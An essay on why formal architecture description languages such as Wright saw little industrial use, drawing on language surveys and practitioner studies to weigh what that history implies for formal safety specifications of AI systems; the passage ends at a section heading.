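# Why industry rarely adopted formal architecture description languages, and what that suggests for formal safety specifications of frontier AI

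## Architecture description languages, safety cases and formal specifications

An architecture description language (ADL) is a notation for describing a software system's main parts and how they interact and fit together. Researchers, most of them in universities, have designed dozens of these languages since the early 1990s. Many are formal, with a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, so a program can check statements written in them. Industry adopted very few ADLs. Woods and Bashroush (2015), in *Modelling Large-Scale Information Systems using ADLs*, found some documented use in consumer electronics, cars and aircraft, but had difficulty finding any large-scale use in the information systems that run banks and other businesses.

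Some people want AI developers to write formal safety specifications, which are machine-checkable statements of what an AI system, or the software around it, must or must not do. Much like the ADL designers, they offer precision and automatic checking in place of prose that each reader can interpret differently. The precedent has little force for AI if engineers turned down ADLs because of faults peculiar to those languages, but it is much more worrying if they did so because nobody's work depended on the description being right.

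### From drawings to checkable descriptions

A software architecture is the large-scale design of a system, above the level of individual lines of code. *A Classification and Comparison Framework for Software Architecture Description Languages*, an influential comparison by Medvidovic and Taylor from 2000, describes architectures in terms of components, connectors and configurations. A component computes or stores data, and may be as small as one procedure or as large as a whole application. Components interact through connectors, such as procedure calls or shared variables. The configuration is the arrangement of the components and connectors. Medvidovic and Taylor count a notation as an architecture description language (ADL) only if it states all three explicitly, though they also report that researchers agreed little on what an ADL was.

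Engineers were drawing architectures long before anyone proposed a formal language for them, usually as boxes and lines with a label like "client-server" or "layered system". Allen and Garlan (1994), in *Formalizing Architectural Connection*, granted that such drawings can be useful documentation but complained that their meaning is generally unclear. For example, a line between two boxes that stands for a shared variable may mean that either component can read the variable at any time, that one designated component must set it first, or that either component must set it first. The drawing is the same in each case, but a component that works under one of these designs can fail under another.

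According to Allen and Garlan, engineers may therefore be unable to analyse a drawing for consistency, since it contains nothing definite to analyse, and they have "virtually no way to check" that the finished system is faithful to it.

### A deadlock found before any code exists

Allen and Garlan's language, Wright, treats each connector as a set of small protocols. A connector has roles, which specify how each participant should behave, and a glue, which specifies how the participants' actions fit together. Both use a subset of CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), an established algebra for describing processes that synchronise on shared events.

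Suppose a team is designing a service in which a client must open a session before it sends a request. The people responsible for the server have a different idea. To save memory, their server waits for a request first and opens a session only then. On a whiteboard both halves look fine. In the manner of Wright, the connector comes out like this:

```
role Client = open -> request -> reply -> Client  |~|  TICK
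role Server = request -> open -> reply -> Server  []   TICK
glue = Client.open -> Server.open
       -> Client.request -> Server.request
       -> Server.reply -> Client.reply -> glue    []   TICK
```

An arrow means "and then", and `TICK` is successful termination. The two choice symbols differ in where the choice lies. With `|~|` the client itself settles whether to make a call or to stop. With `[]` the server has to go along with whichever of the two the rest of the system picks. (Allen and Garlan wanted this distinction so that a description could separate a participant that may use a service from one that is obliged to provide it.)

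The connector is defined as the glue and both roles running in parallel, where an event happens only if every process with that event in its vocabulary is ready to take part in it. The client starts a call with `open`, and the glue accepts. The glue can then only pass the `open` on to the server, but the server will accept only a request or the end of the whole interaction, so the connector deadlocks. The request cannot arrive, because the glue takes no request from the client until the server has received its `open`. The interaction cannot end either, because every process must be ready to end it and the client is in the middle of a call.

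Allen and Garlan call a connector deadlock-free if, whenever it can make no progress, the last event was successful termination. Formally, for every history of events *t* and every set of events *R* that the connector may refuse after *t*, if *R* contains all the connector's events, then last(*t*) = `TICK`. The session connector breaks this rule with a history one event long, ⟨`Client.open`⟩. A model checker, a program that explores every state a finite description can reach, will find that history before anyone has written the client or the server. A casual test of the running software could easily miss the fault, because a client that connects and then quits without making a call terminates cleanly. Allen and Garlan used a commercial model checker called FDR, which can test CSP descriptions for deadlock and several other faults. According to the University of Oxford's *FDR* summary, users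 can also investigate why a test failed.

The repair is to have the server role begin with `open`. A more useful result applies when the team attaches real components to the connector. In Wright, each component has ports, which state how it behaves at a given point of interaction. Allen and Garlan's theorem covers any connector that is deadlock-free and whose glue never goes beyond what the roles allow. If each port passes a compatibility check against its own role, the connector with those ports attached is also deadlock-free. A compatible port can differ from its role as long as, in every situation the protocol can produce, it continues the protocol in some way that the role could have. A server port that still waits for a request first therefore fails against the repaired role, and the team can discover this without the client's description. Allen and Garlan compared the check to type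 checking in programming languages, which catches the misuse of a procedure without running the program.

Allen and Garlan's examples are only a few lines each, yet the checks revealed a mistake they had not noticed. In two of their shared-variable connectors, the glue allowed an immediate finish but the role responsible for setting the variable did not. The checks also confirmed that a connector they had named "Bogus" could deadlock.

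Automatic checking limited what the notation could express. Allen and Garlan kept their descriptions finite so that a model checker could explore every state. The finite subset cannot express the simple requirement that data leave a pipe in the order they entered it. The full version of Wright can state that requirement but has no automatic check for it. CSP's underlying model could not represent timing at all.

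### Code that departs from its description

Suppose the team repairs the description and the checker passes it. Six months later a programmer rewrites the server's start-up code, and the server goes back to waiting for a request first, so the deployed system hangs. The checker still passes the description because it examines only the description, not the code.

Conformance is agreement between a description and the system as built. Drift is the loss of conformance as the system changes and its description does not. Wright addresses the complaint that engineers cannot analyse a drawing. The complaint that they cannot check the system against a drawing applies almost as strongly to a Wright description, although a precise description gives them something definite to compare the code with.

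Researchers knew that these were separate problems. Mary Shaw and David Garlan listed seven capabilities that an architecture notation might have, including analysis and verifying that an implementation adheres to its specification. They concluded that all ADLs let people capture a description but few supported anything else. In 2000, Medvidovic and Taylor called this too harsh, arguing that a number of the languages gave considerable support for most of the seven. Bucaioni, Di Salle and colleagues look back over more than thirty-five years of research in *Architecture as Code* and still list misalignment between descriptions and systems as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of any widely used standard language.

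A proof that an architecture description is free of deadlock applies to the system only if the system behaves as described. Someone has to make sure it still does after every change to the code.

### Three kinds of safety document

People use "specification" for AI safety documents that have little in common. An imaginary AI office assistant that can send email on behalf of staff is enough to show how they differ.

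A behaviour document is a developer's prose statement of how its models should act. One line might read, "The assistant should check with the user before sending a message the user would not expect." The staff who train and test the model read the document, as do users and outside critics who want to hold the developer to it. They need no special training to read it, and they can disagree about what it requires.

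A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A one-sentence example is "The assistant is safe enough for our 200 office staff because a person approves every message before it is sent, as a design review and three months of logs show." This is still prose, but a reader can challenge the claim, the reason and the evidence separately. The main reader is whoever has to accept or refuse the risk, such as a regulator, a customer or an executive.

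A formal safety specification for the same assistant might contain this line: for every message *m* and time *t*, if sent(*m*, *t*) then approved(*m*, *s*) for some *s* < *t*. The specification is mainly for a program to read, and few people outside the engineering team will look at it.

These differ somewhat in meaning as well as in formality. The formal version replaces "would not expect" with "approved" because a program can look up an approval but not an expectation (unless it asks another AI model for a judgement, which makes the rule vague again). An employee who clicks "approve" forty times a morning without reading satisfies the formal rule but defeats the purpose of the behaviour document. Somebody working on the safety case ought to notice this, since its claim concerns a particular office and its evidence includes the logs.

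The documents can also support one another. A proof that the mail software satisfies the formal line would be good evidence in the safety case. But as in the session example, the proof would be conditional, because it covers only the mail software as the engineers modelled it. If the assistant can also send calendar invitations, it has a way out that the proof does not cover.

ADL researchers also disagreed about who would read a description. Medvidovic and Taylor describe one camp that wanted simple, possibly graphical notations to help people understand a system, and another that wanted formal semantics, model checkers and compilers. Language designers had mostly gone to one extreme or the other. Rich Hilliard and Tim Rice, architects who worked on large command-and-control systems, argued in *Expressiveness in Architecture Description Languages* (1998) that description and communication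 are the most common and most critical uses of architectural information on large projects. Wright's best feature, its automatic check, does not directly help with either.

### The reported reasons for low adoption

General accounts of ADLs tend to give a few reasons for their low adoption. The tools were too immature for teams outside the original research group to rely on, and documentation was scarce. The languages served only very specific needs, and they had no built-in way for users to add concepts or analyses. People who repeat these reasons often omit a fifth, which is that the languages were poorly integrated into the software life cycle, from requirements through coding and testing to release and maintenance.

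The narrow scope of ADLs left Hilliard and Rice without something fairly basic to an architect's job. Most ADLs gave them a single view of a system, its structure of components and connectors, but they also wanted to record which decisions a designer may not change, which lower-level decisions the designer still has to make, and what is left to the implementation. Because they lacked a language that covered all this, they had fallen back on the words "will", "shall" and "may", in the style of military specifications. Likewise, a programmer reading the session example can't tell whether "open before request" is a promise to a customer or a default that anyone may alter.

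The complaint about extension is separate but related, because a narrow language would matter less if its users could extend it. A team that needed timing in Wright would have had to follow Allen and Garlan's suggestion to keep the framework of roles, ports and glue but replace CSP with another formalism. Few product teams would take on such a research project to finish a design document.

Poor integration into the life cycle is the reason most closely related to drift. When the programmer rewrote the server's start-up code, the change presumably went through a build, tests and a release. None of those steps involved the description, and better manuals would not have changed that.

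The usual sources for the list are Paul Clements's 1996 survey of ADLs, a 2005 working-group report and a 2010 review. They support it less strongly than three citations might suggest.

Medvidovic and Taylor describe Clements and Kogut's survey as an exhaustive questionnaire about the characteristics of each language, which the language's own design team filled in. The answers record what the designers said their languages offered in the mid-1990s. The survey came too early to establish why companies later did not adopt the languages, and its respondents were the designers rather than those companies.

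*Architecture Description Languages in Practice Session Report* (Woods and Hilliard, 2005) is a four-page account of a working group that met over two days at a software architecture conference in Pittsburgh. (Hilliard also wrote with Rice.) Ten years later, Woods and Bashroush cited the report and one other paper to support their view that industry rarely adopted ADLs partly because most had a narrow focus and their strengths didn't match what practitioners needed. Narrow focus is one of the usual reasons given, but the mismatch is a broader criticism than any of those, because a language could have excellent tools and manuals and still be good at something practitioners didn't need. Woods and Bashroush wrote that many academic ADLs probably could work in an industrial project, but that there is often "no strong reason" to use one.

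In the abstract of the 2010 review, *Architectural description languages (ADLs) vs UML*, Pandey writes that ADLs "emerged and vanished" over about two decades, and that only a few became popular with practitioners, each in a specific domain. Meanwhile, the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a general diagram notation that some people hesitate to call an ADL, became the de facto standard for documenting architectures. Pandey then asks what went wrong. The review cites both Clements's survey and a document from the 2005 working group, so the three works are closer to one continuing discussion than to three independent findings.

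Good evidence shows that industry rarely adopted architecture description languages and that working architects complained about their narrow scope. The claims about tools, documentation, extension and the life cycle need separate evidence, from surveys of the languages and from the people who might have used them.

### Four levels of use

"Low adoption" also needs a measure. Woods (2018), a doctoral thesis that surveyed 51 ADLs, graded each language by how far its use had spread beyond its creators. The scale ran from languages with only illustrative examples to those that industrial teams had applied on real projects. This works for grading languages but is less useful for safety specifications, where the concern is what happens to the document after it is written. A company can write a formal description on a real project and never open it again.

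Woods and Bashroush ran into this when a financial firm asked for a description of its main system. Senior managers agreed that the description was important. They had not settled whether it was to be a living document or a snapshot for planning that the firm would then deliberately abandon. Four levels of use keep such cases apart:

1. Written once. The document exists, and nobody revises it when the system changes.
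2. Kept current. Somebody revises it as the system changes. Dated revisions that follow the system's releases are good evidence of this, and a promise to update is not.
3. Checked by outsiders. People who did not write the document, and do not answer to those who did, compare it with the system and can report a mismatch.
4. Able to change a decision. A failed check or a reported mismatch can stop or alter a release, a purchase or a design. The best evidence is a case where that happened. A rule that gives somebody the power to do it is weaker evidence, but it counts.

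The levels often build on one another, but they don't have to. A planning snapshot may change one large decision and then go out of date, and a developer may keep a document current for years without letting any outsider examine it. A document counts as used if somebody keeps it current or if it can change a decision, and as ignored otherwise. An outside check doesn't make it count as used if the checkers find a mismatch and nobody acts. By this measure, the session description fell to the first level when the programmer rewrote the server's start-up code, although the file had not changed and still passed its check.

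## What surveys of the languages found

Four studies published between 2000 and 2018 compared the languages themselves. They can be used to test the claims that ADLs had weak tools and a narrow scope. They are much less useful for explaining why companies rarely adopted the languages, because none of the comparisons involved asking companies.

### The first ten languages

Medvidovic and Taylor started in 2000 with eleven languages that researchers commonly called ADLs. They excluded two, LILEANNA and ArTek, because neither states a system's configuration explicitly. In ArTek, each connector names the component ports it attaches to, so a reader has to go through every connector to see how the system fits together. They then added ACME, a format for moving descriptions from one ADL to another, which made ten, although they admitted that ACME was not strictly an ADL. They also argued against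 counting UML, because it obscures components and connectors within other concepts, such as classes. Companies did adopt UML, so a definition loose enough to include it would make industry's use of ADLs look more common.

All ten languages had some kind of tool, but most of the toolsets concentrated on one job. Wright's tools did little besides analysis, for example, and SADL's mainly checked that a detailed description was faithful to a more abstract one. Medvidovic and Taylor sorted tools into six categories: guidance during design, multiple views, analysis, refinement, code generation and changes to a running system. Only C2 and Darwin had something in every category. (C2 was their own project, and some of their criteria came from their experience with it.)

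SADL, ACME and Wright generated no code. With Darwin, MetaH and UniCon, programmers wrote each component in an ordinary programming language, and a compiler joined the components as the description specified. Medvidovic and Taylor pointed out that this approach does not guarantee that a component behaves as described, and that nothing updates the description when the code later changes. Such a compiler would probably have connected the client in the session example to the rewritten server without reporting an error.

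The tools also fit poorly into the software life cycle. MetaH required every component to contain a loop calling a particular scheduling procedure, so a team had to modify any existing code it wanted to reuse. UniCon needed wrappers around databases and spreadsheets. The tools for Darwin, MetaH, Rapide and UniCon treated an incomplete description as an error, even though descriptions are commonly incomplete while architects are still designing.

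### Three languages in industry

Woods (2018), in *Addressing Energy Efficiency in System Design*, covered many more languages. The thesis is mainly about the energy that software uses, and Woods surveyed ADLs to find out whether an existing one could help architects reason about it. Woods searched four research databases and the proceedings of four conferences for work published between January 1991 and May 2016, then followed citations forwards and backwards. This produced 135 candidates. Woods dropped 84 of them, using five exclusion criteria:

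- minor extensions or different versions of a language already in the survey
- languages that focus on a single area of analysis, such as concurrency
- languages whose publications gave too little detail to answer the survey's questions
- languages unsuited to describing software at the architectural level, such as hardware design languages
- sources not in English, along with short papers, technical reports, slides and most book chapters

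Woods graded the remaining 51 languages by how far their use had spread, and graded their tools separately. Combining the two sets of grades in the thesis's appendix gives these counts:

| Furthest reported use | No tool | Prototype tool | Research tool | Commercial tool | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative examples only | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 (33%) |
| Experiments to investigate the language | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 (24%) |
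| Creators' case studies of outside problems | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 (24%) |
| Research projects by other people | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 (14%) |
| Real projects by industrial teams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 (6%) |
| All languages | 23 (45%) | 9 (18%) | 15 (29%) | 4 (8%) | 51 |

In the text of the thesis, Woods reports that 58% of the languages had been used only by their creators, for examples or experiments, while the appendix gives 57%. The text gives 26% for case studies, 12% for outside research projects and 6% for industry, so its figures add up to 102%. The differences are small, and in both versions only about a fifth of the languages had a user outside the group that created them.

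The three languages that reached industry were AADL, Koala and MetaH. All three are for embedded systems, the software inside products such as aircraft and televisions, and companies helped create each one. Honeywell developed MetaH. Philips developed Koala by extending Darwin, a university language. More than twenty industrial and academic organisations worked on AADL, which took key concepts from MetaH and ACME. Over half of the 51 languages targeted no particular domain, and none of those reached industry. Company involvement did not guarantee adoption. Volvo and Continental helped develop EAST-ADL, a language for car electronics, but Woods found it only in research projects.

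This method misses industrial use that nobody published. Woods thought there was unlikely to be much of it, because researchers would benefit from publicising it. That is reasonable for researchers, but a company may prefer to keep its designs private, and the method also excluded technical reports and slides, where engineers sometimes write about their work.

The grades can also hide substantial applications. Medvidovic and Taylor reported that Weaves had been part of satellite telemetry systems that reached a million lines of code or more, and that SADL had kept a 200,000-line power-control system at the Tokyo Electric Power Company consistent with its reference architecture. Woods grades both languages at the case-study level. That may well be correct if the creators did the work, but it groups Weaves with languages that had much smaller trials. The 6% figure is probably an underestimate,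 although it would have to be several times too low to change the overall conclusion.

### Weak tools as cause or effect

The table at first appears to be strong evidence that weak tools kept users away. Of the 32 languages with no tool or only a prototype, 27 were never used beyond examples and experiments, compared with 2 of the 19 with better tools.

Much of this pattern follows from the definitions. Woods calls a tool "research" if it is a full implementation that researchers have applied to realistic problems, and "commercial" if people other than its creators have used it in industry. A language without serious users therefore can't score well on tools, however good its software is. We can also learn little from the fact that no language with a research tool reached industry, because Woods would have graded the tool as commercial if it had.

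Outside use could also have led to good tools, rather than the other way around. A university group has little reason to spend years polishing an editor and a checker for a language nobody has asked for, and it may find funding for that work only once outside users appear. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether good tools or outside users came first, but the appendix gives only the year of each language's main publication.

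Eight of Medvidovic and Taylor's ten early languages had research or commercial tools by Woods's grading, against 11 of the other 41. Two of the ten (Darwin and MetaH) had users outside their creators' group, as did eight of the other 41, which is about 20% in both cases. If tools were the main obstacle, the early languages should have spread further. The numbers are small, though, and a research tool may still be far from what a company needs. Woods considered industrial adoption unlikely without practical tools, which seems right to me, but better tools did not noticeably help these languages find users.

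### One view of the system

Woods also checked which of six viewpoints each language could represent. The functional viewpoint covers a system's components and their interactions. The others are concurrency, information (how the system stores and moves data), development (how programmers organise the code), deployment (which machines run it) and operation. All 51 languages could represent the functional viewpoint, and 36 of them (71%) could represent only that one. Ten could represent deployment, four development and three concurrency. None could represent information or operation.

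*The analysis of architectural languages for the needs of practitioners* (Ozkaya, 2018) found a similar result in a larger set of 124 languages, which rarely supported the physical, deployment and operational viewpoints. Woods observed that most architects spend much of their effort on matters such as deployment, so most ADLs were at best a partial solution.

All three industrial languages covered more than the functional viewpoint. Across the whole survey, 5 of the 15 broader languages had users outside their creators' group, compared with 5 of the 36 purely functional ones. This is weak evidence that breadth helped adoption, although a language may also become broader because its users ask for more.

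Support for quality properties, such as speed, security and reliability, was similarly limited. Twenty-eight languages (55%) had no way to record them. Nineteen had general-purpose name-and-value pairs that an architect could use to record them, and only eight had anything more specific. (Woods's conclusions give about 7% for this last group, but eight out of 51 is 16%.) Even when a language could record a property, its tools did not necessarily use it. Medvidovic and Taylor found that ACME, Aesop and Weaves let architects attach arbitrary notes to a component but did nothing with them.

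Automatic analysis was supposed to be a major advantage of ADLs over drawings, yet 24 of the 51 languages (47%) offered no realistic way to do it. Seventeen supported analysis directly, but eight of those had no tool at all, and only six had one beyond the prototype stage. Wright is not one of the six because Woods grades its tools as prototypes, even though its creators could use a commercial model checker. Woods concluded that researchers had often not considered how to motivate others to use their languages.

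Excluding languages that focus on a single area of analysis removed many that offered some analysis, so 47% is probably too high for the field as a whole. It may also have removed languages that would have added to the count for concurrency. But the remaining 51 were meant for general description, which makes it more striking that 36 of them had only one view.

The comparisons contain less evidence on whether users could extend the languages. Medvidovic and Taylor left extensibility for future work. Woods recorded four languages whose extension mechanisms could support analysis. Ozkaya found that extensible languages most often used XML, a general text format, to extend their syntax. This lets a user add a new kind of element to a description, but someone still has to define the element's meaning in the checker. Ozkaya also found that most of the 124 languages had no discussion forum or similar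 venue, so a team stuck on such a problem would have had few people to ask.

### Difficult notations and unbuildable designs

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ozkaya and Kloukinas (2013) suspected that the languages themselves were the problem. They compared thirteen ADLs on whether a program could in principle analyse the descriptions, how usable the notation was, and whether the language prevented designs that nobody could build. None did well on all three.

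Ozkaya and Kloukinas's main complaint about usability concerned process algebras, the family of notations that includes CSP, which Wright uses. Six of the thirteen languages used one, and Ozkaya's later analysis found that process algebras were the most common formal method among formal languages. Ozkaya and Kloukinas argued that practitioners face a steep learning curve and are likely to write incorrect specifications because they don't understand what the notation means. This is plausible, but they did not test any users. They took the claim about the learning curve from a survey of practitioners by Ivano Malavolta and colleagues.

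They demonstrated unbuildable designs better with an example from Rajeev Alur and colleagues. Two programs adjust the amounts of uranium fuel and nitric acid in a nuclear plant. One program adds a unit to each amount and the other doubles each, and the two amounts must be equal afterwards. In Wright, an architect can write a glue that makes one program finish both updates before the other starts. If both amounts begin at 10, they both end at 22 or both end at 21, depending on which program goes first.

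In the real plant, however, the programs run separately, and neither has any information about the other's progress. The uranium store might receive the addition first while the acid store receives the doubling first, which leaves 22 units of uranium and 21 of acid. The Wright description hides this fault because its glue rules out the bad order. The architect can repair the design by adding a central controller that both programs must go through, but that is a different architecture from the one in the description. Detecting such cases is also undecidable, which means no program can give the right answer for every possible description. Six of the thirteen languages allow designs with this fault.

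This would be a serious defect in any specification that people rely on, but it explains little about adoption. Ozkaya and Kloukinas were developing their own language, XCD, to avoid the problems they listed, and they called the availability of tools a secondary problem. Industry's choices also do not match their criteria closely. Of the languages they compared, Woods found only AADL and Koala in industrial use, and neither lets users define their own connectors. Both rule out unbuildable designs, but so do Darwin, UniCon, C2 and LEDA, for which Woods found no industrial use.

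Koala is harder to reconcile with the view that better formal analysis would have won over industry. It has no formally defined meaning, so nobody can check a Koala description for deadlock as they could with Wright. Its main purpose is to generate C code from a description of a product's structure, and Woods records more than 100 developers using it.

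## What software practitioners said they needed

Despite Koala's success without formal analysis, many practitioners told researchers that they wanted more analysis than their notations offered.

### More formality and better usability

*What Industry Needs from Architectural Languages* (Malavolta, Lago and colleagues, 2013) is a survey that later researchers often start from. Malavolta and colleagues interviewed 48 practitioners from 40 IT companies in 15 countries, and each practitioner also filled in a 51-question questionnaire. The survey counted any language that people use to represent an architecture, including UML, which Medvidovic and Taylor had argued against calling an ADL.

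The practitioners were generally satisfied with their languages as design tools, but dissatisfied with the analysis features and with how little they could record about quality properties. Malavolta and colleagues concluded that an architectural language needs to be both more formal and easier to use.

Practitioners can consistently ask for both formality and usability, even though the most formal notations, such as CSP, have a reputation for being the hardest to learn. The two requests mostly concern different parts of the job. Formality lets a tool analyse a description, and usability determines how much work the engineer does before the tool can start. An engineer could reasonably want to know that the session connector deadlocks after the client's `open` without wanting to write any CSP. Programmers already work this way with type checkers, which rest on a formal theory that few of their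 users have studied.

It's also possible that some of the 48 practitioners wanted formality and others wanted simplicity, in which case a single language might satisfy neither group. Medvidovic and Taylor had seen a similar split among the language designers, and a conclusion about practitioners in general can't rule out a split among the practitioners.

Malavolta and colleagues also found that the languages in use came mostly from industrial development rather than academic research. This agrees with Woods's survey, where companies had helped create all three of the languages that reached industry. But Malavolta's finding may largely reflect UML's popularity, since UML came out of industry and, according to Ozkaya's summary of the Malavolta survey, practitioners were using it instead of ADLs.

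The same researchers discussed requirements in *The Road Ahead for Architectural Languages* (Lago, Malavolta and colleagues, 2014). They wrote that industry still lacked well-accepted languages that were ready for use, and they examined usability under three headings: how a language is defined, what mechanisms it offers, and what tools support it. Formal syntax and semantics belong only under the first heading, so a designer who perfected them would still have most of the work left to do. For the next generation of languages, the researchers looked to model-driven engineering, in which engineers write models and programs generate code or other models from them. They also discussed the limitations of this approach.

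### Practitioners who had never heard of ADLs

Most practitioners may never have considered an ADL. In *What is Software Architecture to Practitioners*, Ozkaya (2016) asked 20 questions of 50 people in Turkey, 39 from industry and 11 from universities. Among those who considered architecture when designing software, 68% did not know of any ADL.

The usual reasons for not adopting ADLs, such as poor documentation and narrow scope, can't explain why someone who has never heard of Wright doesn't use it. By Ozkaya's percentages, at most 16 of the 50 participants both considered architecture and knew of an ADL, and a third of that group did not know that ADLs could support analysis.

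Engineers' ignorance of ADLs still needs explaining. If ADLs had rescued many projects, engineers would probably have heard about it from colleagues. A lack of education in architecture doesn't obviously explain the ignorance, because 77% of the participants had some background in the subject from courses, seminars or research.

The participants seem to have learned little about analysis. Ozkaya asked them what a software architect does. The answer Ozkaya treated as most complete was that the architect divides a system into components and then analyses them and their interactions for quality. Of the participants who had taken or taught a course on architecture, 87% chose something else, as did 60% of the academics. Ozkaya took this as a sign that practitioners know too little about architecture. I think some of them may have been describing their jobs accurately, since an architect whose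 employer never analyses designs has no particular reason to choose the answer that includes analysis.

Ozkaya reports that 85% of participants, apparently counting only those who considered architecture, were interested in checking software for correctness at design time. Such interest is easy to express, and analysis ranked lower when people discussed the notation they actually used. Among UML users, 41% wished that UML supported architectural analysis, while 63% wanted techniques that were easy to learn and use and 75% wanted visual notations.

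Ozkaya argued that practitioners would be "very likely to use" a language that combined all three, and was developing one called XCD. In XCD, an engineer writes contracts for components and for the protocols between them, in a style that some programmers already know. The contract for the server in the session example might let it accept a request only when a session is open. A tool translates the whole description into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker, which looks for deadlocks, misuse of a component's services and several other faults. XCD is a sensible answer to the request for both formality and usability, though in 2016 it still lacked a finished visual notation.

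Ozkaya's prediction doesn't follow from the survey, because no participant had to choose XCD over UML, learn it before a deadline or keep a description up to date in it. Ozkaya also estimated that 80% of participants built systems that could benefit from architectural specification, but this counted anyone who answered yes to at least one of four questions. One of these asked about long-lived projects that need constant maintenance, which describes a lot of ordinary software.

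### What it means to use UML

In Ozkaya's survey, 89% of participants used UML to specify architectures. Other studies found much lower use. *AngularJS in the Wild* (2016) reports that Marian Petre interviewed 50 practitioners over two years and found that 35 did not use UML at all, partly because of the overhead of the notation. De Olveira's survey, *When Does UML Software Modeling Pay Off?* (2026), found that 97 of the 394 people who gave a clear answer (24.6%) used UML in their daily work.

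Petre and Ozkaya asked different questions, which accounts for some of the difference between their results. A designer who draws two class diagrams a year can truthfully say that they use UML for architecture and that they don't use it daily. But wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two samples probably contained different sorts of people.

Even regular users of UML often treat it as a shared notation for informal sketches. *A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins* (2026) reports that Harald Störrle's online survey of practitioners put informal use at 70–79%. It also describes interviews and a survey by Cherubini and colleagues, who found that developers draw diagrams mainly to communicate and often discard them once the task is done. But another study, covering three companies and an online survey, found that informal diagrams also serve as valuable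 documentation.

UML's popularity is therefore poor evidence that industry had accepted architecture descriptions and only wanted a friendlier syntax. A sketch made to be thrown away never gets past the first level of use. Drift doesn't matter, because nobody will consult the sketch after the code changes. It may be ambiguous in the way Allen and Garlan complained about, but its author is often in the room to answer questions. A formal description takes much more effort, which is usually worthwhile only if people keep using the description.

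### The effort of keeping a model current

de Olveira has the best figures on what that costs. The analysis covers 405 practitioners who answered between June 2013 and July 2023. They responded to 46 statements on a five-point scale, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and to three open questions about how their organisations used UML, what got in the way and when modelling was worth the effort. These are some of the results:

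| Statement about UML or modelling | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models support discussions about integrating applications | 90.9% |
| Organisational culture affects how people use UML | 85.6% |
| Time pressure is a reason to put code before models | 85.2% |
| Synchronising models with code would help | 81.9% |
| Creating and maintaining models takes considerable effort | 80.2% |
| Using only selected diagrams reduces complexity and inconsistency | 78.1% |
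| Keeping several models consistent is difficult | 65.7% |

Only about a quarter of these practitioners used UML daily, but most did not dislike it: 60.8% disagreed that it fails to meet project needs, and 51.5% disagreed that it is essentially an academic language. They thought models were useful but felt they lacked the time to maintain them. They preferred to compromise by modelling less, and 68.6% said models were used mainly for abstractions and critical cases.

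de Olveira concludes that modelling pays off when its expected value in a particular setting exceeds the effort of creating, interpreting, updating and integrating the models. Put so generally, that is close to a definition of paying off. The useful detail is that much of the effort comes after somebody has written the first version. A better editor or a gentler notation would reduce the initial cost but do little about the rest. The 81.9% who wanted synchronisation were asking for help with conformance.

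The high percentages call for some caution, because participants were reacting to statements that somebody else had written, and few engineers would object to having their models and code synchronised. The analysis also pools ten years of answers, so it can't show whether opinions changed. De Olveira published it in October 2026 and relates it to specification-driven development, in which written specifications guide AI coding tools, but the questionnaire did not evaluate those tools and the last answers date from 2023. If AI agents can now update models easily, the complaint about effort may already be weaker than these figures suggest.

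In a more recent survey by IcePanel (2026), which sells software for drawing architectures, respondents' most common complaint by far was the difficulty of keeping documentation up to date. They described architectures drifting, and documents becoming so outdated that people stopped trusting them. IcePanel has a commercial interest in this finding, but it is consistent with earlier academic research.

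Melo (2015) studied how practitioners document architectures and check code against them. Existing documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated. Practitioners often checked conformance by hand or not at all, and the tools for checking it were not widely used or well known. They said they skipped documentation or checking mainly because they lacked time or saw no need for it.

Automation would help a team that lacks time, but not one that sees no need, because that team can ship its software, and presumably keep its customers, whether or not the description is accurate. "No time" can also be a polite way of saying "no need", since teams usually find time for work that must be done before a release. A survey that records only the stated reason will therefore tend to overestimate how many teams would adopt a better tool.

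### Connecting several descriptions

Practitioners who have several descriptions of a system also face the problem of linking them. For *Architecture Knowledge Representation and Communication Industry Survey*, Gebreweld (2023) contacted 124 architects at a large Dutch bank, and 45 responded. Most of the 34 questions were open-ended. Most respondents used general-purpose tools, and Gebreweld found no established method specific to finance. The survey's main recommendation was a new architectural element to link the descriptions that architects produce for different stakeholders.

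ADLs have been criticized as too narrow, and a language with more views would better suit architects who have to serve several audiences. But each extra view also has to be kept consistent with the others, and about two-thirds of de Olveira's respondents already found that difficult. The bank's architects asked for a linking element, which suggests that adding views without connecting them would not have satisfied them.

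Gebreweld also cites work by Capilla and colleagues on why companies rarely adopted systems for managing architectural knowledge, which includes the reasons behind a design as well as its structure. They identified the effort of capturing this knowledge as the obstacle. These systems did not depend on process algebra or model checking, so difficult mathematics can't fully explain why companies neglect architecture descriptions.

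### Who answered

None of these surveys used a random sample of the software industry. Malavolta and colleagues surveyed 48 practitioners, and even in a random sample of that size, a reported 50% could mean anything from about 36% to 64% of the wider population. Their practitioners came from 40 companies, which limits the influence of any one employer, but all 45 of Gebreweld's respondents worked for the same bank. Melo's final survey went to GitHub users with public email addresses and more than 100 followers, and fewer than 8% replied. Prominent open-source programmers may document software quite differently from engineers who build aircraft controls.

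Ozkaya received 38 completed surveys from 224 emailed requests and 12 from 20 requests made through personal contacts. Ten people replied that company policy prevented them from taking part. If their employers worked in defence or on other sensitive systems, the survey missed some of the places where formal methods were most likely to be in use. Ozkaya also considered interviews, but most practitioners were unwilling to spare the time.

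Surveys of architects can also miss relevant people because, as Bucaioni and colleagues point out, people who are not architects often make architectural decisions. A programmer who changes the order in which a server starts up has made such a decision, perhaps without realising it, but would be unlikely to receive a questionnaire about architectural languages.

The most informative respondents would be teams that had tried a formal ADL on a real project and then abandoned it, because they could say whether the notation, the tools or the upkeep made them stop. If Ozkaya's 68% figure is even roughly right, surveys of general practitioners will include very few such people, and most opinions about ADLs come from people who never used one.

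## Reports from companies that used an architecture description language

Some teams used an ADL on a real system and published an account of it. Nearly all of these accounts describe successes, so they are weak evidence of why other teams gave up, but better evidence of what a description has to do for a company before anyone there will maintain it.

### Ten million lines of code and a wiki

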